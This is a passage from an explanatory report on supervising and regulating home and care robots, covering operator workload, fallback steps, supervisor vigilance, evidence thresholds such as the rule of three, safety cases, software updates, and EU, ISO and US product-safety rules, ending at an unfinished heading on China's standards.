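NEO's owners book their sessions, so 1X can plan how many experts it needs. Unplanned requests for help are harder to staff. If ten hospital delivery robots each need two minutes of help three times an hour, they need 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 minutes of help an hour, which would keep one operator busy the whole hour without a break.

The delays begin long before that, because requests don't arrive neatly one after another. With five robots the operator is free half the time, but a robot that gets stuck while another is being helped still has to wait. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait is

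*W* = *t* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

where *t* is the average length of an intervention and *u* is the share of the operator's time that the robots need. With eight robots, *u* is 0.8, so the average wait is 2 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 8 minutes. (If every intervention took exactly two minutes, the wait would be half as long.)

The formula assumes that requests keep coming at the same rate however long the queue gets. In a small group this is too pessimistic, because a stuck robot has stopped working and so can't run into a new problem. The last column of the table allows for this by assuming that each robot works for an average of 20 minutes between interventions.

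| Robots | Help needed per hour | Average wait if requests keep coming | Average wait if stuck robots make no new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 min | 0.5 min | 0.2 min |
| 5 | 30 min | 2 min | 0.9 min |
| 8 | 48 min | 8 min | 2.2 min |
| 9 | 54 min | 18 min | 2.8 min |
| 10 | 60 min | grows without limit | 3.5 min |

The waits in the last column are shorter, but the robots lose working time. With ten robots, about two are waiting or getting help at any moment. One operator could look after three robots on the pessimistic assumption, or five on the other, and keep the average wait below a minute.

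Both columns also assume that the robots get stuck independently. If a faulty update or a Wi-Fi failure stops all ten at once, the last one waits 18 minutes.

Average waits also don't show how long the most urgent requests take to answer. A robot holding up a man who has started to sway needs help immediately, while one stuck behind a laundry trolley can wait. Operators can take urgent requests first, but this helps only if the robot detects the urgency and the operator can drop the current job. Some work shouldn't enter the queue. Eide and Holt require live supervision whenever a robot physically assists someone, so a person must give full attention to a ten-minute transfer from bed to chair for its whole duration.

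### What a robot does while it waits

A robot that must wait several minutes needs a safe way to do so. The five compulsory steps for unexpected events in Eide and Holt's Levels of Earned Autonomy, F1 to F5, suit this kind of wait better than they suited the curtain fire. Suppose a robot carrying soup along a care-home corridor finds a fire door shut.

- F1: It secures what it is holding, by levelling the tray or setting it on a nearby table.
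- F2: It announces its status, for example "I can't get through and I'm waiting for help."
- F3: It withdraws to a safe position, out of the way of walking frames and trolleys.
- F4: It notifies the responsible person.
- F5: It waits for a person to intervene.

The scheme penalizes a robot that gets out of trouble by luck instead of by following the steps. This is a good rule, because a robot that delivers the soup by pushing at the door until it happens to open could hit someone on the other side next time.

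As in the fire, the robot should notify someone at once rather than wait until the fourth step. It can send a second message to report where it has stopped.

The last step also needs a time limit, after which the robot tries to reach the next person on its list. A humanoid that needs power to stay upright should sit down well before its battery runs out. Some tasks have no safe waiting position. A robot that has lifted a resident halfway out of a chair can't withdraw to the wall, so it should start the lift only if another person is already present or it can lower the resident without help.

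### Inattention among supervisors

Robots that rarely need help solve the queueing problem but create another, because the operator seldom has anything to respond to. For conditional autonomy in a care home, Eide and Holt propose a limit of 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one every 400 hours. The delivery robots in the example need help 1,200 times as often. With ten robots working together at Eide and Holt's limit, an operator would get one request every 40 hours, about once in a full working week. An operator who also had to watch for errors that the robots didn't report would see almost nothing but normal operation.

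People are bad at watching for rare events. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and had to report the occasional double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

Reliable automation makes people less watchful, especially when they have other tasks. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people do two simulated flight tasks by hand while an automatic system managed the engines. People noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. When watching the engines was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures. A parent who supervises a robot while cooking and answering emails is therefore more likely to miss a failure than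 one who only watches the robot.

These were laboratory tasks, and none involved a household robot, so the percentages won't carry over. But the pattern also appears outside the laboratory. An Uber test car was driving itself when it killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and US investigators found that she looked back at the road about a second before the impact.

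Telling supervisors to concentrate harder is unlikely to fix this. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they miss. An operator's screen could occasionally show recorded robot failures, as long as the operator is told immediately afterwards that they were tests. Shorter shifts should also help.

The robot should also stop before it asks for help, if stopping is safe. An operator who has been thinking about something else needs time to work out which room the robot is in, what its gripper is holding and who is nearby, and until then nobody can properly supervise its movements.

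### The supervisory function in EU law

Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, a person supervising autonomous mobile machinery need not watch it constantly. Annex III defines the supervisory function as remote, non-permanent surveillance through a device that receives information or alerts and can give the machine limited orders.

The supervisory function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of how the machine is operating and moving, and alert them to unforeseen or dangerous situations that need their intervention. The supervisor may use it only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. These actions must be possible only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices are working. If the supervisory function isn't active, the machine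 must not be able to operate.

Guiding a robot through the laundry goes well beyond those orders. A maker presumably couldn't count a session like NEO's as supervision under this section, because the person in the headset is operating the robot.

The condition about seeing makes sense for starting, because a supervisor who restarts a robot without a picture might drive it into a person who has bent down to look at it. In a home, "indirectly" will usually mean through a camera, so a family that blocks the bedroom camera may have to walk over and restart the robot themselves. The condition is odd for stopping if read literally, because a supervisor who has lost the picture has more reason to stop the robot. The simplest solution is for the robot to stop itself when the picture fails.

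Mahler (2024) writes in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* that the regulation does not specify when a person must actually supervise or how companies should staff the role. Standards, other laws or the maker's instructions have to settle that. He also notes that the regulation excludes certain household appliances, so some home robots may not need a supervision function.

Mahler also discusses a provision that would make supervision easier by requiring a robot, where appropriate, to communicate its planned actions to operators, including "what it is going to do and why", in a way they can understand. A supervisor who reads "moving the pan to the sink because the hob is needed" has a few seconds to object that the pan is full of hot oil. There would be almost no time to object if the only warning were the arm starting to move.

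The regulation does not limit how many robots one person may supervise. A company could assign someone ten robots or a thousand if its risk assessment, the applicable standards and any other rules allowed it. At Eide and Holt's proposed limit, a person supervising a thousand robots would get two or three requests an hour. That workload is manageable, but it would not be if a bad update stopped all the robots at once.

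## How much evidence justifies more autonomy

Before a company lets one person supervise a thousand robots, it has to show that the robots rarely need help. Both the company and an owner who wants to leave a robot alone in the kitchen need to know how often the robot fails and how much harm its failures do. Most of the available evidence comes from buildings other than the ones where their robots will work.

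### Chores in 30 unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure AI published a household test of Helix 2.5, its newest model for controlling humanoids. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, announced that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and was doing chores there "without any new training". Figure had already trained a separate version of the model for each chore, using data from other places, but it collected no data in the 30 homes and changed nothing between homes.

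PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) sets out Figure's test rules. The robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold four towels and put them in a basket, or make a bed. The toys, towels and bedding were new to it. There was no partial credit, so leaving one toy on the floor failed the run. If a person had to step in for safety, the run ended and counted as a failure. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure fixed the scoring rules beforehand and the evaluations were blind.

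| Chore | Completed | Success rate | Without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 87 of 140 | 62% | 9% |
| Tidying toys | 56 of 140 | 40% | 5% |
| Making a bed | 94 of 140 | 67% | 11% |
| All | 237 of 420 | 56% | 8% |

The last column is for an identical model that learned the chores without first learning from Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday things. Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that people record the videos with a phone app and wearable cameras.

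Clearing all 14 toys in only about 42% of runs is a better result than it looks, because it corresponds to a 94% success rate on each toy. But a parent who has to look for the last two toys under the sofa may not care that the robot cleared the other 12.

These are Figure's own numbers, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody has independently peer-reviewed them. Figure cautions that general humanoid robotics isn't solved, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The homes were rentals, so presumably no small children were there to undo the robot's tidying.

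Other results are hard to compare with Figure's. Sunday Robotics' 99.1% for folding laundry in unfamiliar homes is far above Figure's 62% for towels, but the two companies may have used different items, time limits and rules about help. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* notes that even evaluations of one model, GPT-6 Astra, on one benchmark, RoboDojo, varied in the task knowledge they gave the model and the number of actions they allowed. In Anthropic's tests, frontier language models still rarely completed a whole task when they controlled a robot's movements at a low level.

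Epoch AI assesses robots on industrial, household and navigation tasks, looking at their reliability, speed, cost and ability to work in new surroundings. For each task, it picks the best-performing robot. This is a good way to track the field, but no robot a family can buy matches the best result on every task.

### Failed chores and dangerous mistakes

A success rate is a poor measure of safety because it treats all failures alike. A run that ends with a badly folded towel counts the same as one in which somebody has to stop the robot from falling on them. Figure's robot failed 183 runs, but the success rate doesn't show how many of those involved a safety intervention. Counting interventions as failures is still a good rule, because it stops a company from claiming success for a run that a person rescued.

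Suppose one robot finishes half its chores and otherwise stops and waits. Another finishes 99% of its chores and knocks somebody over in one run out of a thousand. The second is much more useful, but most families should still choose the first.

Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that is 99% reliable will make 100 mistakes a day. Perhaps 90 of these are fumbled grasps that the robot repeats a few seconds later, nine leave something in the wrong place, and one breaks a glass. These mistakes hurt nobody, but if one mistake in 10,000 injures someone, the robot will cause an injury about every 100 days.

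Raising reliability to 99.9% would stretch this to 1,000 days only if dangerous mistakes became rarer as quickly as harmless ones, which may not happen. A developer who trains a robot to finish more chores will mostly remove the errors that stop it from finishing, but a robot can injure a cat and still finish making the bed.

Whether someone can undo a mistake matters nearly as much as whether it injures anyone. If a robot puts a passport in the wrong drawer or in the bin, the owner can still recover it, but a passport in the bin is lost once the rubbish is collected. Makers should therefore report separate rates of fumbles, permanent damage, near misses and injuries per hour of work near people. A few hundred trials are enough to measure how often a robot fumbles, but injuries should be so rare that this many trials will usually include none.

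### What a clean record can show

A robot that has worked for 400 hours without an accident may be very safe, or it may have been lucky. Suppose its true accident rate is *r* per hour and accidents happen independently. The chance of seeing none in *n* hours is

e^(−*rn*)

The higher the true rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting e^(−*rn*) to 0.05 gives *rn* = 2.996, so the limit is about

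*r* = 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 400 hours without an accident, the limit is 3/400 accidents per hour, or 0.75 per 100 hours. The same calculation works for interventions and shows a problem in the Levels of Earned Autonomy proposal.

For conditional autonomy in a care home, Eide and Holt require at least 400 supervised hours and a rate of no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. Even if a robot needed no interventions in 400 hours, we could only conclude with 95% confidence that its rate is below 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the limit. Showing that the rate is below 0.25 takes 3/0.0025 = 1,200 hours without an intervention. For a robot that does meal rounds for three hours a day, that is 400 days instead of 133.

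The rule also lets a robot pass with one intervention in 400 hours, in which case the upper limit is about 1.2 interventions per 100 hours. The table compares the proposal with a rule that requires 1,200 hours without any interventions.

| True interventions per 100 hours | Chance of passing with at most 1 in 400 hours | Chance of passing with none in 1,200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 94% | 30% |
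| 0.25 | 74% | 5% |
| 0.50 | 41% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 0.01% |

Under the proposal, a robot three times worse than the limit passes one time in five. If its operator may repeat the 400-hour trial, it has almost an even chance of passing within three attempts. But the strict rule fails 70% of robots that are much better than required. A longer trial that allows a few interventions is fairer to good robots. With three interventions, for example, a robot would need about 3,100 hours to show a rate below 0.25.

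Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody has validated their thresholds empirically. They suggest that ROBOWELL, a Nordic research programme on robots in elder care that runs until 2029, could supply the data. Until then, 400 hours seems a reasonable time to wait before supervising less closely, but it doesn't demonstrate the rate listed with it.

Another of their conditions is that when something unexpected happens, the robot must follow the fixed sequence of fallback steps at least 98% of the time. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 150 unexpected events without a mistake. A good robot probably won't meet that many in 400 hours, so the care home would have to stage some, for instance by closing doors along its route.

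The calculation also depends on counting interventions accurately. Eide and Holt count only those "attributable to robot behaviour", so an operator who wants the higher level has a reason to blame an intervention on the resident's walking frame. A helpful carer can also lower the count unintentionally by moving the frame before the robot reaches it. The hours recorded are useful evidence only if future conditions will be similar. A clean record from breakfast rounds doesn't show how the robot will perform at night, when the corridor is dark and a confused resident may be standing in it.

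A single robot can't run long enough to show that it rarely causes serious injuries. Showing a rate below one per 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours without a serious injury, or 34 years of continuous work. A fleet of 1,000 robots working three hours a day would need 100 days, provided that the maker hears about every injury. Eide and Holt cite Diligent Robotics' claim of more than 1.25 million autonomous hospital deliveries. If none of those deliveries hurt anybody, which the total alone doesn't show, the upper limit would be about 2.4 injuries per million deliveries. That would be strong evidence about a robot that carries hospital supplies, but almost no evidence about one that lifts patients.

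### From factories to homes, and from one home to the next

Figure's robots have done much better in workplaces than in strangers' bedrooms. In parcel handling, they turned the barcode the right way about 95% of the time, according to Figure's *Scaling Helix*. They also moved sheet metal for 1,250 hours in the BMW pilot, but Market Business News notes that BMW put up extra safety barriers and partitions and improved the plant's 5G coverage. Those hours are good evidence about motors, joints and batteries, but they can't show how the robot behaves around people, because the barriers were there to keep people away.

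Eide and Holt's ban on carrying evidence from factories to care homes, or from care homes to households, is sensible for good records, except those about hardware, where it is too strict. A battery that has never overheated in 50,000 factory hours is unlikely to start doing so because it is in a kitchen. Bad records should also carry over. If a humanoid robot falls once a week on a level factory floor, those falls should count against allowing it in a home, even if it has never fallen in one.

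Care homes also need to know what a study measured, because a robot that improves people's mood can still be a tripping hazard. A 2025 review of 41 studies of robots for older people, described by Market Business News, found benefits for depression and quality of life but also concerns about safety and usability.

Moving between homes is difficult for a different reason. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) points out that every home has different objects in different places, so a robot has to adapt at many levels at once. Figure's Helix 02 relied on data from the places where it would work. Its successor, Helix 2.5, didn't, which is real progress. But its average success rate of 56% could mean that the robot succeeds about half the time in every home, or that it nearly always succeeds in some homes and nearly always fails in others. A family therefore needs to know how often the robot succeeds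 in its own home.

The rule of three applies to homes as well as hours. If a robot worked in 30 randomly chosen homes without encountering anything that made it dangerous, up to 10% of homes could still contain such a hazard, perhaps a glass door or a very low cot. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 randomly chosen homes with the same result. Extra hours in the same 30 homes wouldn't lower it, and 30 rentals around San Francisco wouldn't support even the 10% limit, because they aren't a random sample of homes.

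A family supervising a robot for an hour a day would need more than three years to reach 1,200 hours, so households will have to rely mostly on evidence from other people's homes, plus a short check for whatever is unusual about their own. They should be stricter about tasks with hot or heavy things, where evidence from other homes matters most.

Simulation can supply as many test hours as anyone wants. A million accident-free simulated hours give an upper limit of three accidents per million hours in the simulator. They set no limit for a real kitchen, because the simulator may have left out something common, such as a dog. The damage GPT-6 Astra did to equipment while operating real arms illustrates the difference between simulated and real conditions.

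Developers can't ethically test a robot by having real toddlers run at it, but they can simulate 10,000 such runs and then repeat a few dozen on the real machine with a padded dummy. If the stopping distances match, the other simulated runs become more believable. If they don't, the developer should throw out the simulated results instead of adding a safety margin to them.

### Arguing for safety instead of passing a test

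When a robot has run for too few hours to show how often it causes serious injuries, its maker needs other reasons to believe that such injuries will be rare. The maker can set these out in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people.

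Suppose a care home wants its robot to do meal rounds without anyone watching. The safety case might start like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| A collision won't seriously injure a resident | Force measurements with a full tray, and stopping tests in the narrowest corridor | A heavier load, or a resident who falls easily |
| Nobody gets another resident's meal | Trials with swapped trays and residents in the wrong rooms | A diet changed by hand after the trays are loaded |
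| Staff come when the robot calls | Unannounced drills, day and night | A night shift with only one nurse |
| It rarely needs help | 1,200 logged hours at this site | A new software version |

Each row supports the others. The home can't collect 300,000 hours, but if tests show that the robot stops gently even when it fails to detect someone, the home doesn't need to prove that the robot always detects people. The last column is the most useful because the manager can use it to check when the argument no longer holds. The robot should go back to supervised rounds on the day a second nurse leaves the night shift.

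The people who write a safety case usually want approval. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, partly because those involved assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. A robot maker that has already sold 10,000 units will be tempted to make the same assumption. Someone outside the company should review the safety case, and the maker should pay them the same whether they accept it or not.

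A pass mark takes less work to check than a safety case and is harder to get around with a persuasive argument, but a good average can hide a serious gap. In an invented example from Eide and Holt, a robot has a weighted average of 857 points, helped by a high score for staying within its limits. It gets only conditional approval because it scores 720 for coping with unfamiliar situations, below the example's minimum of 750. Minimum scores for each ability would therefore work well as evidence for particular claims in a safety case.

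### When the software changes

All this evidence is about the software that was running when it was collected. Eide and Holt point out that a robot that learns on site may be a substantially different system after 90 days. An update can change a robot even faster, as the jump from GPT-5.5 to Astra showed, and a robot that can suddenly do far more can also complete dangerous actions it used to fumble. But Anthropic found that only some new models clearly improved on their predecessors at controlling robots directly.

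The strictest approach is to restart the count of hours after each update. A robot that works three hours a day and gets monthly updates would collect about 90 hours per version. Even with no interventions in that time, the record would only show a rate below 3.3 per 100 hours, which is 13 times Eide and Holt's limit, so the robot could never qualify for more autonomy. Carrying every old hour forward would be just as bad, because the new software could be given autonomy based on the old software's record.

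How much evidence survives depends on how the robot is allowed to change.

| Way of changing | What happens to earlier evidence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Stays valid while the surroundings stay similar | Known faults and security holes remain |
| Gated updates, released only after checks | Applies to one version; tests link it to the next | The checks may miss a new fault |
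| Learning on site | Weakens continuously, and each robot becomes different | Nobody else has tested this robot |
| Learning across a fleet | Grows quickly, but describes software that keeps changing | One bad lesson can reach every home |

A frozen model is the easiest to assess, but the home around the robot still changes, for example when a baby learns to crawl. A robot is only frozen if its memory is fixed too, because a robot that keeps adding to its memory is still learning on site, even if its network doesn't change. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* mentions a system that performed substantially better when it could remember earlier attempts, although its planner and action model stayed fixed.

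For most homes, gated updates look like the best compromise. Before a release, the maker can repeat its old tests, including a reconstruction of every past accident. It can also run the new version on recorded camera images and review each decision that differs from the old version's. It can then update a few robots before the rest. If 10,000 robots each work three hours a day, updating 1% of them would provide 1,200 hours of use in four days. The owners of those robots should know that they are getting the update first. A trial this short can also miss seasonal conditions, such as a Christmas tree in the living room. Updates can include what is learned from the fleet's data, as long as every change passes the checks before it reaches the robots.

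American medical device regulators can approve such changes in advance. A maker normally needs new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a significant change to a device. A 2022 law lets the maker submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. Under the FDA's 2024 guidance for devices that use AI, the plan describes the planned modifications, sets out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without applying again. An update that departs from the plan may need a new application.

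A home robot's plan might allow the maker to retrain the grasping skill on new kinds of cup. The protocol could require 500 grasps of cups that weren't in the training data, with no more drops than before and no grip above the force limit. The maker would have to choose the number of grasps carefully. If the old version drops 1% of cups and the new one drops 2%, the expected number of drops rises only from five to ten, and the test could easily miss the increase by chance. In the impact assessment, the maker might note that a robot that grips cups better will also start picking up full ones.

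The FDA's approach works because a medical device has a stated intended use, and the planned changes have to stay within it. A program that looks for tumours in scans can get better at finding them, but it can't start prescribing drugs. For a general-purpose robot, the written scope would have to set that limit. The planned changes could include better grasping of permitted objects, but cooking, lifting people or a completely new planner would need fresh evidence. A maker that rents its planner from an AI company would also need a contract that keeps the version fixed, or its robots could change without the maker releasing an update. EU law has separate rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour".

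## Product law and safety standards before a robot is sold

Companies that make home robots usually decide for themselves whether the robots are safe enough to sell. Neither the EU nor the United States has an authority that approves ordinary home robots for safety before sale, whereas many medical devices need the FDA's permission. Product laws set the results a maker must achieve, and technical standards describe ways to achieve them, such as force limits and tests.

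Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. In the EU, Mahler explains, authorities presume that a product meets legal requirements if its maker follows standards the EU has recognised as covering them. The maker must still complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the law, before attaching the CE mark and selling the product across the EU.

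### Which standard covers which robot

International standards sort robots by where they work and how they move.

| Standard | Covers | Leaves out | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their integration | Risks from moving around; service and medical robots | Published in 2025 |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks, such as pallet transporters | Robots that have to balance | Published; second edition from 2023 |
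| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | Industrial and medical uses | Published in 2014 |
| ISO 13482, revised | Service robots in personal and commercial use | Industrial and medical uses | Final draft in June 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that may become unstable without power, on legs or wheels | Homes and other non-industrial places | Committee draft in June 2026 |

A committee draft is an early version that experts are still revising. National standards bodies normally comment and vote on a fuller draft before ISO publishes a standard. A final draft needs only formal approval.

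BSI's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* explains that the new standard is needed because ISO 3691-4 excludes robots that balance, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites. Until ISO finishes the new standard, the maker of a factory humanoid has to combine parts of several existing standards and fill the gaps with its own risk assessment.

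A humanoid in a home falls under ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. It has a clause on hazards from wrong autonomous decisions, but it was published years before anyone connected a large language model to a robot arm. The revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, adds requirements for physical contact and for the reliability of safety functions. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is the only one of these standards written specifically for robots that fall over when they lose power. It excludes household use and refers makers to ISO 13482, even though a robot in a home could fall on a toddler.

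The standard that applies to a robot can also change during the day. The draft standard for balancing robots defines an industrial environment as a workplace where the public is excluded or has restricted access. A humanoid restocking a locked supermarket at 3 a.m. arguably works in one. When the store opens at 8 a.m., the same robot becomes a commercial service robot and needs to meet a different standard.

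Even on industrial sites, the draft doesn't cover robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, such as fully teleoperated humanoids. It also excludes hazards from explosive vapour and from loads such as acids, so it would give little help to the supervisor in the earlier example who told a humanoid to wipe benches with solvent. A second part, on integrating these robots into a workplace, is still to come.

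### Machinery law in the EU

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. The original text gave the date as 14 January, which also appears in Osborne Clarke's *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026) and an older European Parliament summary. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* changed it to 20 January, and EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace-safety agency, uses the corrected date.

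Makers have no transition period in which they can choose between the two laws, according to *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers. EU product law also applies to each unit rather than each model, so a humanoid that first reaches the EU market on 21 January must comply with the regulation even if the maker sold identical ones in December.

The regulation may not cover every home humanoid. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that already fall under EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. Official guidance on the old directive describes these appliances as machines for housekeeping tasks such as washing, cleaning and cooking. A robot vacuum with Wi-Fi clearly fits that description. A humanoid that folds towels and loads the dishwasher might fit too, although it can also do things that aren't housekeeping, such as picking up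 a child.

If a humanoid counts as an appliance, its maker has to meet the radio-equipment rules instead of the Machinery Regulation. These rules also require the product to protect people's health and safety, but they contain none of the machinery rules on autonomy, and the maker can assess compliance with the health and safety requirement itself. It would be strange to exempt a 70 kg walking machine from the stricter law because it does household chores. A cautious maker should follow the Machinery Regulation anyway, and one that advertises other uses, such as carrying furniture, would find the appliance exclusion hard to claim. If the maker advertises help for people with disabilities, the robot may also be a medical device and have to meet further rules.

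The regulation sets requirements for autonomy and "self-evolving behaviour" in the machines it does cover. The maker's risk assessment must include hazards that will arise later as the machine changes in ways the maker intends. The control system must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and it must always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe. A supervisor of autonomous mobile machinery may give it only the few remote orders described earlier.

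The rule about a defined task comes close to requiring a written scope. It limits a warehouse transporter considerably, because a task defined as moving pallets between marked lanes excludes nearly everything else. But the maker of a general-purpose robot could define its task as "household assistance", which would cover even hazardous actions such as handling knives. The rule will limit such robots only if authorities or standards require narrower definitions, such as a list of permitted classes of tasks and objects.

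### When someone outside the company has to check

Most makers can carry out the EU conformity assessment themselves. An outside assessor, called a notified body, must take part if the machine belongs to certain categories listed in Annex I of the regulation. These include systems with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to perform a safety function, meaning a function whose failure could immediately increase the risk to people. The list doesn't include autonomy or mobility as such, although Mahler mentions autonomous mobile machinery among the technologies for which notified bodies matter most.

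Suppose a home robot has to stop when a child comes close. Whether a notified body gets involved depends on how the maker builds the robot:

- If a laser scanner stops the motors whenever anything is within a fixed distance, the maker can assess the robot itself.
- If a neural network detects children and keeps learning after sale, a notified body has to assess that detector, but not the rest of the robot.
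- If the maker trains the detector and then freezes it, people can argue about whether its behaviour is "self-evolving". The cautious reading is that it needs outside assessment too, because nobody wrote the rule by which it recognises a child.

The notified body can examine the design and a sample, audit the maker's quality system or check each unit. In every version of the robot, the planner may be a language model that puts bleach next to the orange juice. The planner is the robot's least predictable part, but it doesn't perform a safety function in this sense, so it can reach a kitchen without any outside check.

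A maker could respond by relying only on simple, fixed sensors to protect people. This would often be safer and would avoid assessment by the notified body. But the incentive to do this could also discourage makers from adding a learned detector that recognises a baby under a blanket, which a laser can't do.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The EU's AI Act would have added a second set of requirements for machines that use AI for safety, including rules on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. The EU changed this with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*.

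The Omnibus moved machinery to the part of the AI Act that covers products regulated mainly by their own EU laws. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, manufacturers won't need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. Instead, the European Commission is to add the health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to machinery law. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that lawmakers received this amendment at short notice and argued over it at length. The consolidated regulation of 29 May 2026 on EUR-Lex doesn't include these changes because it predates the Omnibus.

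A single assessment helps a small robot maker, which would otherwise have to document the same child detector twice. But until the Commission adopts its requirements, machines have to meet only the short existing rules on self-evolving behaviour. Mahler notes that machinery law concentrates on health and safety, while the AI Act also protects other rights. A detector that misses people with darker skin more often is a safety hazard under either law, but machinery law may not apply to a robot that obeys people with some accents less reliably.

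Some AI Act duties apply regardless of the machine. An employer's system that evaluates workers from a robot's camera images can be high-risk because of its purpose, and the rules for such systems apply from 2 December 2027. The developer of a general-purpose model that a robot uses for planning has separate duties. Rules for high-risk AI built into products apply from 2 August 2028.

### Consumer safety and cybersecurity in the EU

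The General Product Safety Regulation fills gaps left by more specific laws. It has applied since 13 December 2024 and requires consumer products to be safe throughout their lifespan. Osborne Clarke explains that makers must keep monitoring their products after sale and correct dangerous ones. When makers assess safety, they must consider children, older people and people with disabilities, as well as any ability of the product to learn. These requirements suit family homes better than the ISO force limits, which came from tests on healthy adults. But the regulation doesn't require approval before sale or set a numerical limit on how hard a robot may bump into a young child.

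The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with software, including the maker's servers if the product needs them to work. Since September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The remaining duties start in December 2027 and include assessing security risks, fixing weaknesses and providing updates for the product's expected lifetime. Fines can reach 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

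Neither the DJI nor the SharkNinja vacuum fault described earlier would clearly trigger this law's reporting duty, which requires evidence that somebody malicious has used the weakness. The duty to fix faults without delay would help more, since SharkNinja had left its fault open for months. But that duty generally won't apply to robots placed on the market before December 2027 unless they are later substantially modified, so a family that buys a robot in 2026 will get weaker protection than one that buys the same model in 2028.

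| EU law | Applies from | Outside check before sale |
|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | December 2024 | None |
| Cyber Resilience Act | September 2026 for reporting, December 2027 for the rest | Only for certain product categories |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | For self-evolving safety functions and other listed machinery |
| AI Act, for high-risk AI in products | 2 August 2028 | Machinery now follows its own law |

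Britain's narrower security law requires makers of connected products to avoid shared default passwords, provide a way to report faults, and state how long they will supply security updates. The new EU Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, covers compensation after harm.

### What the US regulator can do

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates most products that Americans use at home. It acts mainly after a product is on sale. Companies must tell the agency within 24 hours of learning about a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The agency can warn the public, negotiate a recall, order a company to repair a product or refund buyers, and ask a court to seize a product that poses an imminent danger.

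In April 2021, after a child's death and dozens of other reported incidents involving the Peloton Tread+ treadmill, the CPSC publicly warned families with small children or pets to stop using it. Peloton at first rejected the warning but agreed to a recall in May. It later paid a penalty of about $19 million, partly for reporting the problem too late. The recall got the treadmill out of homes, but regulators could act only after people had been hurt. A humanoid robot that fell on someone once every 100,000 hours would probably hurt several people before anyone noticed the pattern.

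The CPSC can also write mandatory standards, but the law makes this difficult for a new kind of product. The agency has to show that a rule is reasonably necessary to reduce an unreasonable risk, and that the benefits justify the costs. Few humanoids are in homes, so it has little injury data to support either finding. It must also rely on a voluntary standard instead if that would reduce the risk enough and most companies would follow it.

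In *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*, Ingold (2026) reports that the CPSC has not finalised any mandatory standard for consumer robots that use AI. He adds that the agency has acknowledged a problem with testing AI products before sale, because they can learn from consumers afterwards. Voluntary standards exist, including UL 3300 for service and entertainment robots, but many products designed mainly for children must undergo independent testing. A small toy robot may therefore face more independent testing before sale than a humanoid robot heavy enough to crush a person.

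Other agencies regulate other aspects of the same robot. OSHA covers worker safety, the Federal Trade Commission covers unfair data practices and children's privacy, and the FDA covers medical claims. If a carer trips over a client's humanoid while it is streaming video to its maker, three agencies could have an interest, but none would be responsible for the whole machine.

State AI laws don't fill the gap either. Ingold lists laws in Colorado, California and Texas, each with its own definitions and enforcement. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act concerns the developers of the most powerful models, so it could apply to the company behind a robot's planner, but it doesn't limit how fast the robot may walk towards someone. Colorado's law was written for AI that makes important decisions about people, such as on jobs or loans, not for a robot deciding where to put down a hot pan.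 San Mateo County's proposed permits would cover certain businesses but not private homes.

### China's nine proposed mandatory standards

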